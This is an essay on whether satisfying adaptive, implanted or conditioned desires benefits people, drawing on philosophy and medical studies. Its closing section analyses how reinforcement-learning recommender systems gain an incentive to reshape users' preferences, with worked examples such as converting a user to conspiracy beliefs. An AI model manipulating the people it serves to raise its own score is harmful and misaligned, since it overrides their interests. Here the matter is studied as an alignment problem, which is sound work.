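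He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because it is nice. If they found out about the frames, some might disown the craving and others might find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, but nobody could sincerely go on wanting it for its merits while believing that the frames were the whole explanation. Likewise, the fox couldn't keep believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that his only ground for thinking so was that he couldn't reach them. Someone who plans her character, by contrast, knows why she is doing it. Hunger usually arises unconsciously, but it persists when we learn what causes it. The test therefore distinguishes the fox from the planner, as Elster wanted, without condemning every desire we form unawares.

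Colburn's condition that desires be free of covert influence handles the pill case less well. Suppose somebody tells Arneson exactly what the pill does and then forces him to swallow it. The next morning he loves television, knows why, and thinks watching it is a fine way to spend a life. The pill works even though he knows what it does, so its influence isn't covert. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of independence, so he is free to add another condition that deals with force. Without one, his account implies that forcing the pill on Arneson openly does no damage to the autonomy of his desires, although a cinema manager's covert influence would.

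### Looking at the history

John Christman's historical account, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), supplies a condition of the right kind. The person must not have resisted the process that gave her the desire when she attended to it, or must be such that she would not have resisted it if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be uninhibited and free of self-deception. This doesn't require people to choose their desires. Someone who drifts into birdwatching because her neighbour does it meets the condition, as long as she wouldn't have minded seeing how it happened. Arneson doesn't meet it, because he fought the kidnapper.

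| Case | Endorsement while having the desire | Colburn's covertness test | Christman's historical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox's contempt for the grapes | Passes | Fails | Fails, because he deceives himself |
| Ice cream after the hidden frames | Passes | Fails | Fails, if the viewers would have objected |
| The wife's wish to be obedient | Passes | Depends on her upbringing | Depends on her upbringing |
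| Arneson's pill, openly forced on him | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Arneson's pill, freely chosen | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Christman's verdict on the forced pill assumes that we should compare the man who resisted with the man who now watches television. Pettigrew asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of the successive selves that make up a life. If you install an app that throws you off social media after five minutes, you take an option away from the person you will be in six minutes' time, who badly wants to stay. But you have still run your life as a whole the way you wanted. This example favours treating the whole person as the unit, and on that view the kidnapper diverted Arneson's life from the course he had set. If each self is a separate unit, the television enthusiast has no complaint, because he didn't exist before the pill and so never resisted it.

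Connie Rosati requires that the good suit the person, not that the person be made to suit the good, so her test concerns the direction of the change rather than its cause. Unlike the tests in the table, it might count against even a pill that someone takes willingly, since the cellist becomes suited to the lighthouse only by ceasing to be suited to anything else she knows. But the requirement is hard to apply to learning. A child who can't yet follow a string quartet has to change a lot before quartets suit her, and few people would say this means the music was never part of her good. A defender of Rosati could say that lessons develop capacities the child already has, while the pill replaces what the cellist cares about. This distinction is rough, and religious conversion and military training seem to be borderline cases.

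### A pill that someone chooses freely

The last row of the table is awkward for the autonomy argument, and Arneson himself pressed this point. Rawls's bare person would change any conviction to get more satisfaction. Arneson described an *autonomous* bare person, who adopts this policy after careful reflection of her own. Suppose the cellist thinks about the lighthouse pill for a year, talks it over with her sister, understands what she will lose, and takes it. Now *a* is 1 and the pill scores 5 points to 2, so anyone who still thinks she has thrown her life away needs a reason other than a lack of autonomy.

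The best reply is that she chose the process because she valued satisfaction, without forming any view about whether lighthouses were worth caring about. If the chemist had picked a different bottle, she would have ended up with a passion for beekeeping. So although her choice was autonomous, the desire it gave her was not, and it should get a low weight.

This is a good reply, but it needs refining. If a desire is autonomous only when the person already valued its object, the rule excludes many of the desires that do people the most good. Someone whose friend drags her up a cliff and who comes to love climbing did not value climbing beforehand. It seems better to require that the desire develop in response to its object. This would include the climber's desire, which came from finding out what climbing was like, but not the cellist's desire for the lighthouse, which she had before she set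 foot on the island.

The difference between them seems real, but a desire theorist will have trouble explaining why it matters. If climbing has no worth for her until she wants it, she can't discover anything about it that would make her desire better founded than one from a bottle. A hybrid theorist can say that trying a thing gives people a chance to notice what is good about it, but the desire theorist took up the autonomy argument to avoid saying that.

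### Conditioning oneself

The opposite problem arises for methods of forming desires that bypass reflection but seem harmless. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, compares two people with an urge to bark at anyone wearing a tie. A psychologist kidnapped Jack and conditioned him to do it. Jill lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and barking is the polite way to greet them. If a drug removed the distress of holding back, Jack would no longer benefit from barking, but Jill would still benefit from paying her respects. Noggle calls desires like Jack's alien and those like Jill's authentic.

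Then he introduces Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wants to want to work. When willpower fails, he has a colleague give him a cookie whenever he concentrates, and after three months he is motivated even without the cookies. The conditioning bypasses Hansel's reasoning, much as it did Jack's. But most people would call Hansel's new desire his own, so the problem in Jack's case can't simply be that conditioning bypassed his reflection.

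Noggle uses a third case, Gretel, to argue that the difference between Hansel and Jack can't just be that Hansel consented. Another psychologist conditions Gretel to come back and ask for more conditioning. She consents when she returns, but her consent counts for very little because the earlier conditioning produced it. We could require that the consent itself be formed in an acceptable way, but then we would still have to explain which ways are acceptable.

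Noggle himself proposes that a desire is alien when it comes from a "quasi-belief" that contradicts what the person believes. When people want something as a means, it is usually because they believe it will get them something else they want. Conditioning, he argues, can install a quasi-belief, which produces desires as a belief does but which the person can't find by introspection or correct by argument. A week after cutting himself while opening a box, Noggle reached for a knife and felt an urge so strong that he pulled his hand away, although he still thought the risk trivial. Children learning baseball flinch from the ball long after they are convinced that raising the glove is safer. If the psychologist shocked Jack whenever he failed to bark at a tie, Jack now acts as if barking prevented pain, though he doesn't believe it does.

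Whether Hansel's desire to work hard is authentic then depends on what the cookies taught him, even though he consented equally in either case. If the cookies were his only food all day, he learned that hard work satisfies hunger. Once the cookies stop and he believes this is false, his motivation is alien. If he was well fed and the cookie made him proud of himself, he learned that hard work is good for his self-esteem, which he believes anyway, so the desire is authentic.

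This analysis explains self-conditioning better than consent does, but it doesn't extend to the pills. It treats Jack's urge to bark as a desire for a means of avoiding pain. The usual desire theory already excludes that urge, without appealing to autonomy, because it counts only basic desires. Arneson's pill creates a basic desire, since whoever takes it wants television for its own sake. That desire doesn't rest on a hidden belief that the person's other beliefs could contradict, and Noggle limits his definition to desires that are not basic.

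For basic desires, the defender of autonomy can reuse the reply about the freely chosen pill. Hansel chose both the aim and the method on reflection, and the conditioning only brought his motivation into line with something he already valued, whereas the cellist chose only a method and left the aim to the chemist. Colburn mentions an intermediate case, in which someone who has failed to change her character by open means hires an expert in covert techniques to do it for her. Her decision is open even though the technique isn't, and if she also chose the aim, it seems reasonable to treat the result as hers.

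### When the desire is already there

The strong form is hard to defend when someone already has an implanted desire. It implies that the woman hypnotized into longing for *The Song of Roland* gains nothing from owning the book, however long she goes on wanting it. A woman who grew up in a cult may also still love its hymns decades after leaving. It would be harsh to tell her that singing them does her no good because of what the cult did to her as a child.

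A defender can answer with the weighted score, which discounts satisfied desires but counts frustrated ones in full. Suppose the longing for the book has strength 5 and *a* is 0. The woman is at −5 without the book and at 0 once she has it, so a friend who buys it for her makes her 5 points better off. The hypnotist who supplies both the longing and the book leaves her at 0, where she started, and so does her no good. The score also passes both of Dietz's tests, which require that a person benefits from satisfying a desire she already has or is going to have anyway.

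In effect, the answer applies Fehige's rule, that only frustration matters, to implanted desires alone. The rule implies that taking away the woman's longing would do her as much good as buying her the book. This is odd as a general view of life, but easier to accept for an urge that a stranger put in her head. Noggle similarly thinks that barking may relieve Jack's distress, but that losing the urge to bark would relieve it just as well.

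The hymn singer is still a problem, because singing can at best bring her back to zero. People whose good desires began with an intervention are a problem too. Anna, whose depression has left her wanting only to lie in bed, might recover because a doctor gives her a drug that she neither sought nor refused. She starts to care about her garden and her friends. If these new desires get a weight of 0, recovering has done her no good. The defender should say that the drug removed an obstacle, and that Anna's interest in the garden then grew out of time she spent there. This is believable for most medicines, but it means that knowing a drug started the process isn't enough to decide how much weight the later desires should get.

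### Desires that come from an upbringing

Pettigrew finds in Kant an extreme version of autonomy, in which a person's preferences must arise directly from the will, with no outside cause. No one's desires would meet that standard, because no one chooses the parents, language or temperament that give them their first desires. A cellist, for example, might play because her mother gave her a cello when she was four. If satisfying a desire were good for her only when the desire met this standard, nothing would be good for her.

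Colburn replies that nobody who cares about autonomy should ask for freedom from all influence. He compares how a person explains her commitments with how an observer would explain them. A harpist says that playing well is worthwhile, and an observer would mention this belief when explaining why he practices for hours. If a cult has brainwashed a recruit, an observer would leave out her story about seeing the light, because it had nothing to do with why she joined. The cellist says that she took to the instrument as a child and loves the sound. Her biographer would say the same and also mention her mother, but that wouldn't make the cellist's own account less true.

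Some results of an upbringing are more troubling. A man may believe that his politics rest on argument when a stranger could have predicted them from where his parents live. If he would give up his convictions on learning this, the influence was covert, and he would gain less from seeing his party win. Christman's test has its own problem here, because whether someone would have resisted her upbringing depends on standards that the upbringing gave her. The woman who learned to be obedient would probably have approved of her lessons. Christman can say that lessons like hers stunt a person's capacity to reflect. But people in her community would deny it, and he needs some view of healthy reflection to settle the dispute.

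The weak form at least allows for degrees. Suppose the cellist's attachment to her sister, which she never chose, deserves a weight of only 0.7. Refusing the lighthouse pill then scores 4.2 − 4 = +0.2, and taking it scores higher if the desires it creates have a weight above 0.68, instead of 0.8. The more we doubt ordinary desires, the less autonomous a pill's desires need to be to compete with them. So a defender of the argument has to insist that upbringing and pills differ greatly, and can't do so by pointing out that the pill has an outside cause.

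### Well-being, rights and evidence

Perhaps autonomy matters a great deal without making satisfied desires any better for people. In Pettigrew's example, a government uses subliminal messages to get a reluctant parent to adopt. His wish to adopt had a covert cause, but his love of the child came from living with the child, and he could give an honest account of it to anyone. Even the strong form has to count that love in full. He may well be better off, even though the government should not have manipulated him. Noggle likewise allows that conditioning a man against his will could leave him with no alien desire, if the lesson happened to agree with what he believed. The man could still complain that it was wrong to do this to him, claiming a right against interference that holds even when the interference does him good.

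The autonomy of a desire can also be evidence that satisfying it will benefit the person. If she has tried something, questioned it and still wants it, that is a fairly good sign that it will suit her next year too, whereas a wish that appeared after an advertisement is a poor sign. So on the simplest desire theory, a sensible adviser would trust considered desires more than sudden ones, because sudden ones tend to fade and to interfere with other desires. This reason doesn't apply in the pill stories, where the new desire is certain to last. Readers may distrust that desire partly out of a habit that is useful in ordinary life and that they can't suspend for an example.

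We could also treat control over one's own desires as a good in itself, and subtract *k* from a person's well-being whenever somebody takes that control away, rather than using autonomy to discount each satisfied desire. If someone forces the lighthouse pill on the cellist, she ends up at 5 − *k*, which is worse than +2 if *k* is more than 3. This version fits the hypnotised woman and the hymn singer better than the weights do, because each gets the full benefit of what she now loves but also suffered a separate harm when somebody else decided what she would love.

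The drawback is that autonomy now looks like an item on an objective list. A desire theorist can include it only for people who want it, as one of the hidden desires that Yu describes. The appeal to autonomy also doesn't apply to the cellist, because she takes the pill freely. Those who think she made a mistake must still explain it by what she gave up or what she came to want. Colburn himself claims only that covertly formed preferences are bad for autonomy, and he accepts that readers who don't value autonomy have no reason to be moved by his argument.

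### Why people pursue their goals

Some psychological evidence seems to favour the weak form. In 1999 Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot published a model of "self-concordant" goals, which are goals that fit a person's own interests and values. In studies of this kind, people list their current goals and rate how far they pursue each one because of outside pressure, because they would feel guilty otherwise, because they think it important, and because they enjoy it. The researchers add the ratings for importance and enjoyment and subtract those for pressure and guilt. A student who rates her marathon training 2 for pressure, 3 for guilt, 8 for importance and 7 for enjoyment gets 8 + 7 − 2 − 3 = 10.

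Sheldon and Elliot tested the model on three longitudinal data sets. People with more self-concordant goals sustained their efforts better and so were more likely to reach those goals. Reaching a self-concordant goal also went with a larger rise in well-being than reaching a goal pursued under pressure. A 2002 meta-analytic summary by Richard Koestner and colleagues also linked self-concordance to progress on goals, though progress isn't the same as being better off.

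A goal does people more good when it is their own, as the weight *a* would lead us to expect. But these questionnaires measure why people pursue a goal, not where the goal came from, which is what the autonomy argument is about. After his pill, Arneson would report that he watches television because he loves it, without pressure or guilt, and he would score very high. A daughter who thought carefully before promising her dying father to keep the farm, but who now keeps it mostly out of guilt, would score low. The results fit Heathwood's view, that satisfaction benefits us when its object genuinely attracts us, at least as well as they fit the autonomy argument.

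The researchers in these studies also measured well-being largely by reported mood and contentment, which a desire theorist distinguishes from having what one wants. They didn't assign people their goals at random, so people whose lives were already improving may have found their goals easier to enjoy. To learn whether the origin of a desire matters for well-being, researchers would have to compare people who want the same thing equally strongly and enjoy it equally, but came to want it in different ways.

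## How do people fare when their desires really change?

That comparison would be hard to arrange, but failure, illness and medicine do change what people want, and researchers have followed some of the people affected. They mostly ask how satisfied people are or how they feel. They seldom check whether an old desire has disappeared or weakened, or whether the person has only stopped paying attention to it. The distinction may not matter to a hedonist, but on the desire theory these are three different outcomes.

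### Letting go of one goal and taking up another

When the cellist came to love teaching, half her gain came from losing a hopeless desire and half from acquiring a satisfied one. Psychologists similarly distinguish goal disengagement, letting go of a goal one can't reach, from goal reengagement, taking up another. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* reports that Carsten Wrosch, who helped develop this distinction, expects letting go to spare people further failure and free their resources for other things, and a new goal to give their lives meaning.

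Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, collected 1,421 results from 235 studies, which roughly fit Wrosch's expectations. People who let go of goals more readily reported a little less distress, such as stress, anxiety and depression (a correlation of −0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). They did not report more well-being, such as life satisfaction, good mood or sense of purpose (−0.03). People who took up new goals reported both less distress (−0.21) and more well-being (0.26). The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the differences in well-being between people.

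The 0.26 figure seems to support the proactive view, but opponents of that view can reply, as they do about new hobbies, that a new goal helps satisfy an older desire to be in a good mood.

It is also unclear whether new goals improve well-being or well-being leads people to take up new goals, because most of the studies questioned people only once. Optimists take up new goals more readily (0.41), so some of these people may have been cheerful to begin with. When Riddell and colleagues looked only at experiments and studies that followed people over time, the link between new goals and well-being persisted (0.29), but only 13 results remained. They rate the evidence overall as low to moderate.

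Most of the studies used questionnaires about how easily people usually drop goals or find new ones, rather than following a particular ambition to see whether it disappeared. A new goal doesn't have to involve a new basic desire. Reengagement includes finding another route to the same larger aim or settling for a smaller version of it, so a cellist who joins an amateur orchestra counts as reengaged, just as one who comes to love teaching does. People can also stop pursuing a goal while still wanting it. Several theorists of goal adjustment expect such people to do badly. The simple score would predict the same, because the frustrated desire is still there.

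### Permanent and reversible colostomies

Some bowel surgery leaves patients in a position a little like that of Beth, the prisoner offered a pill that would remove her desire for freedom. In a colostomy or an ileostomy, the surgeon brings part of the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, called a stoma, so that waste empties into a bag. Some of these operations are permanent, while others may be reversed later. Which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy, not on temperament or choice.

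In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 such patients at the University of Michigan, 41 with reversible stomas and 30 with permanent ones. The patients filled in questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. For one measure, they rated how far they agreed with statements about their satisfaction with life. For the other, they placed themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best.

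| Measure | Stoma | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Ladder (0–10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Ladder (0–10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |

The patients with no prospect of reversal became more satisfied, but those who could hope for one did not. The two groups reported similar trouble from their symptoms, so the first group was not simply having an easier time with the bag. Smith and colleagues suggest that hope makes it harder to adapt. People may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while it might still be reversed, and they may compare the present with the better future they hope for.

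Only 33 patients, 19 with permanent stomas and 14 with reversible ones, gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end. Those 33 show the same pattern when analysed alone, so patients dropping out can't easily explain it. Another selection effect is harder to rule out. The researchers excluded answers that patients gave after their stomas had been reversed, and 13 patients reported a reversal by the six-month survey. This left only patients who were still waiting in the reversible group, and some may have been unhappy because the operation was late or in doubt, not because they had hope.

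The study also didn't measure desires. A patient with a permanent stoma whose ladder rating rises may have stopped wanting a normal bowel, or may want it as much as ever and have found other things to enjoy. Interviews offer limited evidence of both. In *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, one patient whose surgeon could guarantee nothing preferred to keep the stoma and said it had become part of them. In *Resilience and vulnerability of post-ostomy patients with early-onset colorectal cancer*, five patients described setting new goals, and one of them had lived for work and now wanted time with family and friends. That is about as close as real life comes to the cellist's change in desires. But other patients in the first set of interviews said they coped better because their stoma was temporary, which is the opposite of what the Michigan figures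 suggest.

### Happy patients who would still pay for a cure

The time trade-off method gets closer to what patients want. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe asking colostomy patients how much time they would give up, if they had ten years to live, to spend the rest with a normal bowel. The median answer was 18 months, or 15% of their remaining lives, although their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. The gap between mood and preference is even wider among kidney patients on dialysis. When they reported their moods for a week, prompted by handheld computers that beeped at random through the day, their moods differed only slightly from those of healthy people. Yet in other research many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

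On hedonism, the colostomy patients' trade looks like a mistake. If a patient's mood is 7 out of 10 with or without the bag, ten years with it are worth 840 points (120 months × 7) and eight and a half years without it are worth 714 (102 × 7), so she loses 126 points by trading. A desire theorist can say that she has a strong frustrated desire that her good mood hides. These patients' feelings have adapted, but their desires haven't changed in the way the desire machine would change them.

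She might still overestimate what she would gain, if she imagines that a normal bowel would make her much happier. Loewenstein and Ubel report an experiment in which people thought about how their feelings after past good and bad events had faded. In earlier work, this exercise had led people to give higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in this experiment it made no significant difference to how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. So, at least among people imagining a disability they don't have, the wish to avoid it doesn't seem to come only from failing to foresee that they would cheer up.

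*Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public. The researchers suspect that former patients relied more on a theory about how bad life with the bag must have been than on their memories of it.

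People do misremember in this way. In *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten scales, and as better on none. But a trade-off also reflects what someone wants now, and a former patient may have come to care more about a normal bowel once she had it back. Then neither group is mistaken, and we face Arneson's problem again: each self prefers the life it leads. The choice matters in practice because health services use such trade-offs to decide which treatments to pay for.

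### Better lives, different scales or lower standards

Someone who rates her life 7 before an accident and 7 a year later may be doing as well as before. She may instead be using the scale differently, so that 10 used to mean climbing mountains and now means a day without pain. Or she may be just as content as before because she asks less of life. Only in the second case is her answer misleading about how she feels. In the third, her rating is accurate, but the philosophical question remains whether being content with less makes her as well off as she was.

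People do change how they use rating scales. Older people mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do, and so report less decline than they otherwise would. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* gives a more puzzling example from patients with spinal cord injuries. Their average rating of their own health fell very slightly between the second and third interviews, yet at the third they tended to recall having improved. One explanation is that they had improved but had also raised their standards. But the recalled gain was small, came from only 44 patients, and could be due to chance.

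To test whether patients' ratings are high because they use the scale differently, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to first rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If patients gave higher numbers in general, they would have rated these circumstances higher too, but they didn't. Patients also ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the other circumstances than people without the illness did, and using the scale differently wouldn't change the ranking.

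Politeness toward their doctors doesn't seem to explain patients' high ratings either. When researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, they told half that the call came from the clinic treating them and the other half that it came from a university studying life satisfaction. The two groups reported the same average satisfaction. These tests make it likely that many patients feel about as well as they report. But the tests can't show whether patients' lives have recovered or their standards have dropped, since either could lead them to give honest high ratings and see their own illness as milder.

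### Drugs that create or weaken a desire

The closest real case to Parfit's injections is the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Patients lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation, and many take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. Some then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. According to *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German clinical guideline, the largest survey found such disorders in 14% of more than 3,000 patients. The guideline also cites a French study in which 46% of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years.

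*The role of dopamine in risk taking* recounts that doctors were surprised to see people with Parkinson's gamble, because they thought of them as cautious, rigid and slow-tempered. A drug that turns a careful saver into a gambler has changed her in much the way the thought experiments describe. Patients on the drugs aren't a random sample, though, and a history of addiction or a taste for novelty makes gambling more likely. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that every compulsive behaviour was more common among patients on dopamine agonists than among those who had never taken them. Most were also more common among current users than among people who had stopped, as one would expect if the drugs sustain the desires.

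It is hard to find out whether patients endorse these desires. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* defines compulsive shopping by impulses that people experience as irresistible, intrusive or senseless, and that lead them to buy more than they can afford. Many patients who fit this description presumably wish they didn't have the urge, like Parfit's regretful addict, and Heathwood could add that an urge without appeal isn't the kind of desire that counts toward well-being. But a definition like this selects for people who are troubled by their urges. A patient who took up betting while on the drug, loved it and could afford it might never get a diagnosis. The PRISM survey also recorded "hobbyism", an excessive devotion to hobbies, in 14.7% of patients, and some of them may be very happy with their new interest. To learn how many, researchers would have to ask patients both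 on and off the drug, and the answers might differ.

Semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, can by contrast reduce craving. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment. Those on the drug reported less craving and drank less on drinking days, but they didn't drink on fewer days. The trial was small and short, and it focused on craving and consumption, not on whether people were glad to want alcohol less.

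Drugs like this are awkward for the simple score. Suppose a woman has a nightly craving for ice cream, of strength 5, and always satisfies it. A drug that removes the craving lowers her score by 5 points a night, ignoring any effects on her health. If she had long wished to be free of the craving, satisfying that wish can make up for the loss. If she had no view about it, the simple score implies that she has lost something, while Fehige's rule, which counts only frustration, implies that she has lost nothing. I suspect most people would agree with Fehige here, though they might hesitate if she had loved her ice cream.

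### Contentment and deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen thought adaptation made contentment an unreliable guide to how well poor people are doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he discussed a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen thought their answers reflected how little they had learned to expect. He proposed judging lives by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life.

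Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capabilities approach with him, gives a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust.

A doctor can check reports about health. If the widows were as ill as the widowers, their answers were misleading about their health, whatever we think about well-being. Nussbaum's case raises a further problem, because the women may have described their feelings accurately. An objective-list theorist can still say that hunger was bad for them. A desire theorist can reply that women who have stopped asking for a clean well probably still want, for its own sake, not to be in pain and not to bury their children, and that dirty water continues to frustrate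 those desires. This reply fails only if deprivation has reduced their basic desires as well.

*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) points out that few writers conclude that adaptive preferences should be disregarded entirely. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference determines whether it is one of these. The stoma patient who now puts family before work would pass this test if she endorses the change on reflection. The test respects her judgement, but a woman who has learned to approve of expecting little would also pass it, as she would under the endorsement theory of autonomy.

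The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to applying Sen and Nussbaum's argument to disability. Many disabled people report that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be non-disabled. Outsiders often attribute this to adaptation, but Barnes argues that they can do so only by assuming that disability is bad. Everybody adapts to bodily limits, but nobody dismisses a tall woman's contentment because she gave up wanting to be a jockey. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that a physical disability in itself makes a person different, not worse off, though it can bring particular hardships and other people can do great harm by how they treat disabled people.

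The studies of mood support Barnes on one important point, since healthy people expect patients to be much unhappier than they really are. *It must be awful for them* adds that raters' own health affects how they distinguish between more and less severe conditions, so an outsider's rating is not a neutral standard for correcting a patient's. The trade-offs support her less, because many colostomy and dialysis patients, who live with these conditions, would give up a good deal of life to be rid of them.

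Those patients had all lost something, however, usually through an illness that was itself frightening. Someone born deaf has had no such loss, and may have built her friendships, her work and her first language around signing. If she would not give up a month of her life to hear, then under the desire theory there is no frustrated desire to count against her deafness. The colostomy patient who would give up eighteen months to live without a colostomy does have a frustrated desire, even though the two women might report the same mood.

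## Why would a system that learns preferences tend to change them?

The researchers who questioned those patients did not influence what the patients wanted. But a music service that counts skipped songs also chooses the songs its listeners hear, so it may change their taste even if no one at the company planned to.

### How the incentive arises

A recommender system picks songs, articles or videos for each user, and engineers build it to raise a score such as the number of clicks. They treat a click as a sign that the user wanted the item. A simple system recommends whatever the user is most likely to click next. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that led to a higher total score over many steps. What someone clicks tomorrow depends on what she wants tomorrow, which depends partly on what she saw today. So recommendations that leave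 her with wants that are easy to satisfy earn a higher total, and training reinforces them just as it reinforces recommendations she liked from the start. The program doesn't need a plan to change her wants, or even an internal description of them.

This requires recommendations to affect wants, which is plausible because preference and behaviour cause each other, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). People often do a thing because it is easy or in front of them, and only afterwards come to like it. It also requires some wants to be easier to satisfy than others. According to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they are, because more material exists for some tastes than for others and because a person with one strong taste clicks more than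 a person with several mild ones. The usual scores also don't account for the change itself, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would score well as long as she stayed engaged.

An online shop's system might learn to shift customers' tastes because somebody chose the reward function badly or tested the system too little. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that most research on the subject assumes this kind of accident. A company could also do it deliberately, which would need less explanation because the motive would be the company's.

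### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. The reward function doesn't change, so using it to represent a person's preferences means assuming that they stay fixed while the system learns and acts. This static-preference assumption does little harm in a program that sorts someone's photographs for an afternoon, but much more in one that selects her news for ten years.

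Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set *S* of states of the outside world
- a set *Θ* of states the person's mind can be in, each written *θ*
- a set *A* of actions
- a transition function *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* leads from world *s* and mind *θ* to world *s*′ and mind *θ*′
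- a reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each *θ*, which gives the value that a person in that state of mind would put on the step from *s* to *s*′

The parameter *θ* covers anything in a person's mind that affects her ratings, including moods and beliefs. So it can change even when her basic desires don't, for example when the commuter learns that the bus has become quicker than the train. Only some changes in *θ* raise the puzzle about pills.

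Because the same step can have different values for different states of mind, somebody has to decide which *θ* does the rating. A recommender trained on clicks settles this by default, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Over *H* steps, its total is in effect

total = sum, over steps *t* = 0 to *H* − 1, of *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

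where *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is her state of mind at step *t*. This is close to Heathwood's concurrence requirement. It also credits the system for satisfying desires that the system itself produced, as the proactive view does.

Carroll and colleagues argue that making *θ* part of the state of the world, so that the old model can handle all this, only hides the decision about which *θ* to judge by. The most natural way of doing it rates each moment by the person's mind at that moment, as in the formula above, but nothing in the mathematics makes that the right choice.

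### When changing someone pays

Suppose a person wants X, which the system can supply half the time, so leaving her preferences alone earns 0.5 a period. The system could instead supply Y for one period. She doesn't want Y yet, so that period earns 0, but afterwards she wants Y and no longer wants X. Y is easy to supply, so each later period earns 0.9. Over *H* periods, leaving her preferences alone earns 0.5*H* and changing them earns 0.9(*H* − 1).

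| Periods | Leave her wanting X | Make her want Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Leave her |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Leave her |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Change her |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | Change her |

A system's optimisation horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. In this example, the system leaves her alone if its horizon is two steps but changes her if it is three. Instead of using a fixed horizon, engineers often multiply a reward by a factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less. With no end date, leaving her alone is then worth 0.5/(1 − *γ*) and changing her is worth 0.9*γ*/(1 − *γ*). The system does better by changing her whenever *γ* is above 5/9, or about 0.56, and a designer who cares about long-term engagement would set it much higher.

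Trying to change her can raise the system's expected total even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose one period of Y changes her with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her wanting X. Over ten periods, a single attempt gives an expected total of 8.1*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*), which is more than the 5.0 the system would get without trying if *p* is above about 14%. It matters more whether the new want lasts. If it faded after one period and the system had to renew it each time, the average would be 0.45 a period, less than the 0.5 she brings in already. If it lasted two periods, the average would be 0.6. Supplying X more often also weakens the incentive to change her, but over ten periods the system would have to supply X more than 81% of the time to remove it.

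With her original preferences, she would give the ten periods of Y a total of 0. The score never includes that rating, because she no longer has those preferences by the time she receives most of the Y.

A system can have an incentive to change a person's preferences even if the person would hate the change beforehand. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob currently rates being left alone at 10 a period and seeing conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at +100. Over two periods, showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three periods, the totals are 100 and 30. A system that maximises the total over three or more periods will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected to this more strongly than to anything else it could do.

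They also prove a general version for a simple class of cases, in which the person has only two possible states of mind, nothing is random, and the change can't be undone. If her long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her. The loss from changing her happens once and the gain recurs every period, so over enough periods the gain outweighs any finite loss. The theorem doesn't cover wants that fade, where the example above suggests the incentive is weakest.

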